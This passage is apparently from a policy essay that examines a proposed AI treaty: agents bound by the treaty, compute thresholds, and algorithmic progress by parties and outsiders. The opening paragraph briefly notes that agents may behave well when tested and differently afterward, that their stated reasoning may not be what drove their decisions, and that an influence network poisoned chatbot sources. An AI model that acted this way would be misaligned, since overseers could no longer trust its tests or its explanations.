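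The proposal faces serious technical objections. An agent may behave well when it detects a test and differently afterward, and its written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. When several agents divide a project, each may find its own part lawful even though the whole project is not. Governments could also try to corrupt the sources that agents consult. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A tribunal's rulings in a protected database would be much safer evidence than what an agent finds online.

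Partners would also have to check that a government was not running other agents in a hidden data center or at a friendly company, and that each new model still obeyed the treaty. That would require many of the inspections the proposal is meant to replace. If an outsider's agents had no such limits, the parties might see their own agents' restraint as another reason to leave.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

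Limits on computing power weaken over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their treaty begins supervision at training runs of 10²² operations. If the trend continued, a run of that size would in about four years produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

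Small clusters would become more dangerous too. Sixteen H100 chips, the most an owner could keep outside a supervised facility, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half their rated speed. After two more years of progress at the same rate, they could achieve the same result in just over five months. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to supervise ordinary computers.

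The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that a small team trying a different approach on common hardware would be much harder to find.

An outsider would not be bound by the research ban. If its methods became three times as efficient each year while the parties' methods stayed the same, after two years it could match them with a ninth of their computing power. A party that watched only for new data centers and chip purchases would overestimate how long the outsider would take to catch up.

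Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary improvement. An outsider that kept a similar discovery secret could catch up with the treaty's parties before any of them had a reason to give notice of withdrawal.
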